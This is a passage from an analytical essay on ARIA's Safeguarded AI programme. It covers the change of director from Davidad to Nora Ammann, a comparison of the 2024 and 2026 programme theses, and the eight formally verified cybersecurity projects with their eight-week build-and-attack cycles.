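### ARIA's case for fixed terms

ARIA borrowed term limits from DARPA and defends them mainly by arguing that they create urgency. A director with a fixed time to show results has to cut projects that aren't working and put more into the ones that are. People from universities and companies may be more willing to take the job if they can return to their fields afterwards. Pippy James, the deputy chief executive, described stasis as ARIA's enemy. ARIA doubts that progress comes from continuity, and it presents its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders".

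ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, has handed over a programme herself. She started HACMS, a DARPA programme on verified software, which John Launchbury and then Raymond Richards managed after her. The three later wrote an account of it together. In the programme's best-known demonstration, professional hackers tried and failed to take control of a Boeing helicopter in flight. According to ARIA, DARPA later named HACMS its most influential programme of the decade.

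So a programme of this kind can succeed under several managers. But HACMS kept the purpose Fisher gave it, which was to show that people could build vehicle software that resists attack. Unlike Ammann, her successors did not need a new argument for why the work mattered. HACMS is also famous because it succeeded, so it can't show whether changing managers generally helps or harms. That would require comparing many programmes that changed managers, including failures, with similar ones that didn't, and ARIA cites no such comparison.

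Fixed terms allow a director to commit a large sum to an approach and leave before anyone knows whether it worked, a drawback that ARIA does not discuss. In November 2025 Davidad explained the transfer of £18m to the tools, and by the end of April 2026 he was no longer responsible for delivering them. The programme lost less knowledge than it might have, because he stayed as an adviser and Ammann had taken part in the decision. But fixed terms would also apply to a director whose colleagues knew far less.

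### The 2024 and 2026 theses

Ammann's name is on the thesis ARIA published in May 2026. It restates the whole programme, whereas davidad's revisions had adjusted his original text.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees | Let large numbers of AI agents model and verify systems far faster, and on a larger scale, than people can |
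| Gatekeeper | The central product, and eventually the only route by which anyone uses very powerful AI | No longer central, though certified controllers with monitors and backups remain a possible application |
| World models | A common language for models from different fields | The same aim, with storage and checking designed for AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation to train specialised AI | No separate part; the money goes to tools that AI agents can use |
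| Applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity first, physical systems as the tools mature |
| How it would reduce AI risk | Countries and companies agree to restrict powerful AI to gatekeepers | Society becomes harder to harm with AI |

The programme's mathematics changed least. Researchers are still looking for one language that can combine many kinds of model and uncertainty, and a specification can still set a limit on the chance of harm. Ammann compared the most ambitious version of this work with the relational model of 1970, which gave computer scientists a common way to organise data and led to the database language SQL.

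Proof certificates also survived. A certificate is evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves the error in a grid's frequency at every step. The square of the error can then serve as a certificate, because halving the error always cuts its square to a quarter, from 16 to 4 to 1. Anyone who confirms this knows the error can never grow, without simulating every possible disturbance. For a complicated system, no person could guess a suitable quantity, so researchers train a neural network to find one and use a small, trusted program to check it.

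Most of what the 2026 thesis adds concerns scale. Existing proof software stores its work as text files meant for a person to read. Ammann wants a database in which many AI agents can each work on their own copy, try different routes to a proof and merge the results. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so every theorem in it would be true as long as the checker and its basic assumptions were sound. It would also keep a record of failed attempts.

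If AI agents produce most of the proofs, mistakes will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which no proof covers. One group of projects is therefore designing ways for a small human team to examine them, for instance by showing the team unusual cases that a specification allows. The thesis also raises the question of how a regulator can be sure that a proof applies to the product actually on sale.

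Ammann dropped the political plan because she judged that an international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time. The replacement needs no treaty, since a water company can install verified software whatever other countries do. But it does less, because verified software only limits what a dangerous AI can break into, while a gatekeeper would have limited what the AI could do at all.

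The protection is partial even within computer security. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects excluded attacks that rely on badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering, physical leaks such as a chip's power use, or tricking people. ARIA estimated that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. The protection would not stop an AI that got its way by persuading people.

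The new thesis doesn't depend on davidad being right about alignment, since nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Trust matters more when AI helps write the specification, because a flawed specification could allow exactly what its users feared. Ammann's open questions include whether alignment methods will keep working as AI advances and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Davidad had already answered such questions far more confidently to Vals.

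### The eight cybersecurity projects

The clearest product of the new direction is the second Technical Area, which now covers applications. On 20 May 2026, under Ammann, ARIA opened a £20m call for three to six teams to build verified software and one to attack it. It later announced eight projects totalling £22m. ARIA says the work ranges from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

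The case for spending this money on proofs is that they can rule out attacks that testing may miss. For example, a program might set aside space for a message of 100 characters. If it doesn't check the length, an attacker can send 101 and overwrite whatever is stored next to the message, perhaps data that determines users' permissions. Testers may never try that length. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every possible length, so an attacker could not get in this way.

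People have known how to do this for decades, but it took too long. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. ARIA expected each of its teams to have two to four people for at most 15 months. At that rate, a team of four could verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months. Most software that people rely on is far larger, so the projects can succeed only if AI does most of the proving.

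ARIA had some grounds for optimism. In a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. AI has improved considerably since then. But the tasks were separate exercises with the specification already written, which leaves out much of what makes a real system difficult.

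The projects run in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets its specification.
2. For one week, independent attackers who have been able to watch the work try to break the result, and they document any successful attack.
3. In the last week, the team studies their report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

If the attackers get in, the team learns what its specification or assumptions left out. This is a harder test than asking reviewers whether the research looks promising, and it gives results every two months. A project running from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for eight cycles. ARIA allowed an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.6m over eight cycles, which is around half of a typical grant. Much of the grant may therefore pay for AI to search for proofs.

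*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from within ARIA, describes the hoped-for result as an effort on the scale of the worldwide repair of computer systems before the year 2000. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter.

AI companies are moving into the same area. In October 2026, less than two months after the first projects were due to start, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. The result supports ARIA's belief that AI can make such proofs practical, but it also raises the doubt that ended the original TA2, about whether public money is buying something companies would soon have done anyway.

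ARIA is better placed this time because its teams can choose a harder target every eight weeks, while the TA2 organisation would have followed a two-year plan. The teams can also work with the people who run critical infrastructure, whose systems may be of little commercial interest to an AI company. Whether this is enough will depend on which targets they choose. ARIA had published no results from the attackers by late 2026.

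### Whether the agenda survived

Safeguarded AI kept most of its problems and methods but replaced its main claim about how solving them would make AI safer. A mathematician who joined in 2024 to study proofs about uncertain systems could carry on under the same contract, but someone who joined because they wanted the world to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper would find the programme no longer had that aim.

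ARIA has also moved Safeguarded AI from the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI", which it used for its programmes in this field, to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where it is listed next to a programme named Scaling Trust. A programme's heading affects who applies and what they expect. The new heading fits how Ammann describes her own work. In MATS's *Nora Ammann*, she says she wants outsiders to be able to verify claims about AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, from computer chips upwards.

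Ammann's thesis put into one document a direction that she and Davidad had reached together, rather than overturning his plan. Before he left, Davidad had stopped the original TA2, moved its money and lost hope in international agreement, and ARIA had already turned the applications towards cybersecurity. ARIA can fairly claim that the programme continued after its founder stopped running it, but the programme no longer rested on his original argument, much of which he had abandoned himself.

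A successor who disagreed with davidad would have been a better test, either by defending the gatekeeper after he had lost faith in it or by dropping the mathematics he still valued. Ammann has since asked whether progress in AI justifies another call for applications in 2027, and her decision could lead her away from his plans. A new call might bring back electricity grids, medical devices and the other physical systems for which davidad first designed the programme. Any new project would have to be short, because funding for the whole programme is due to end in December 2027.
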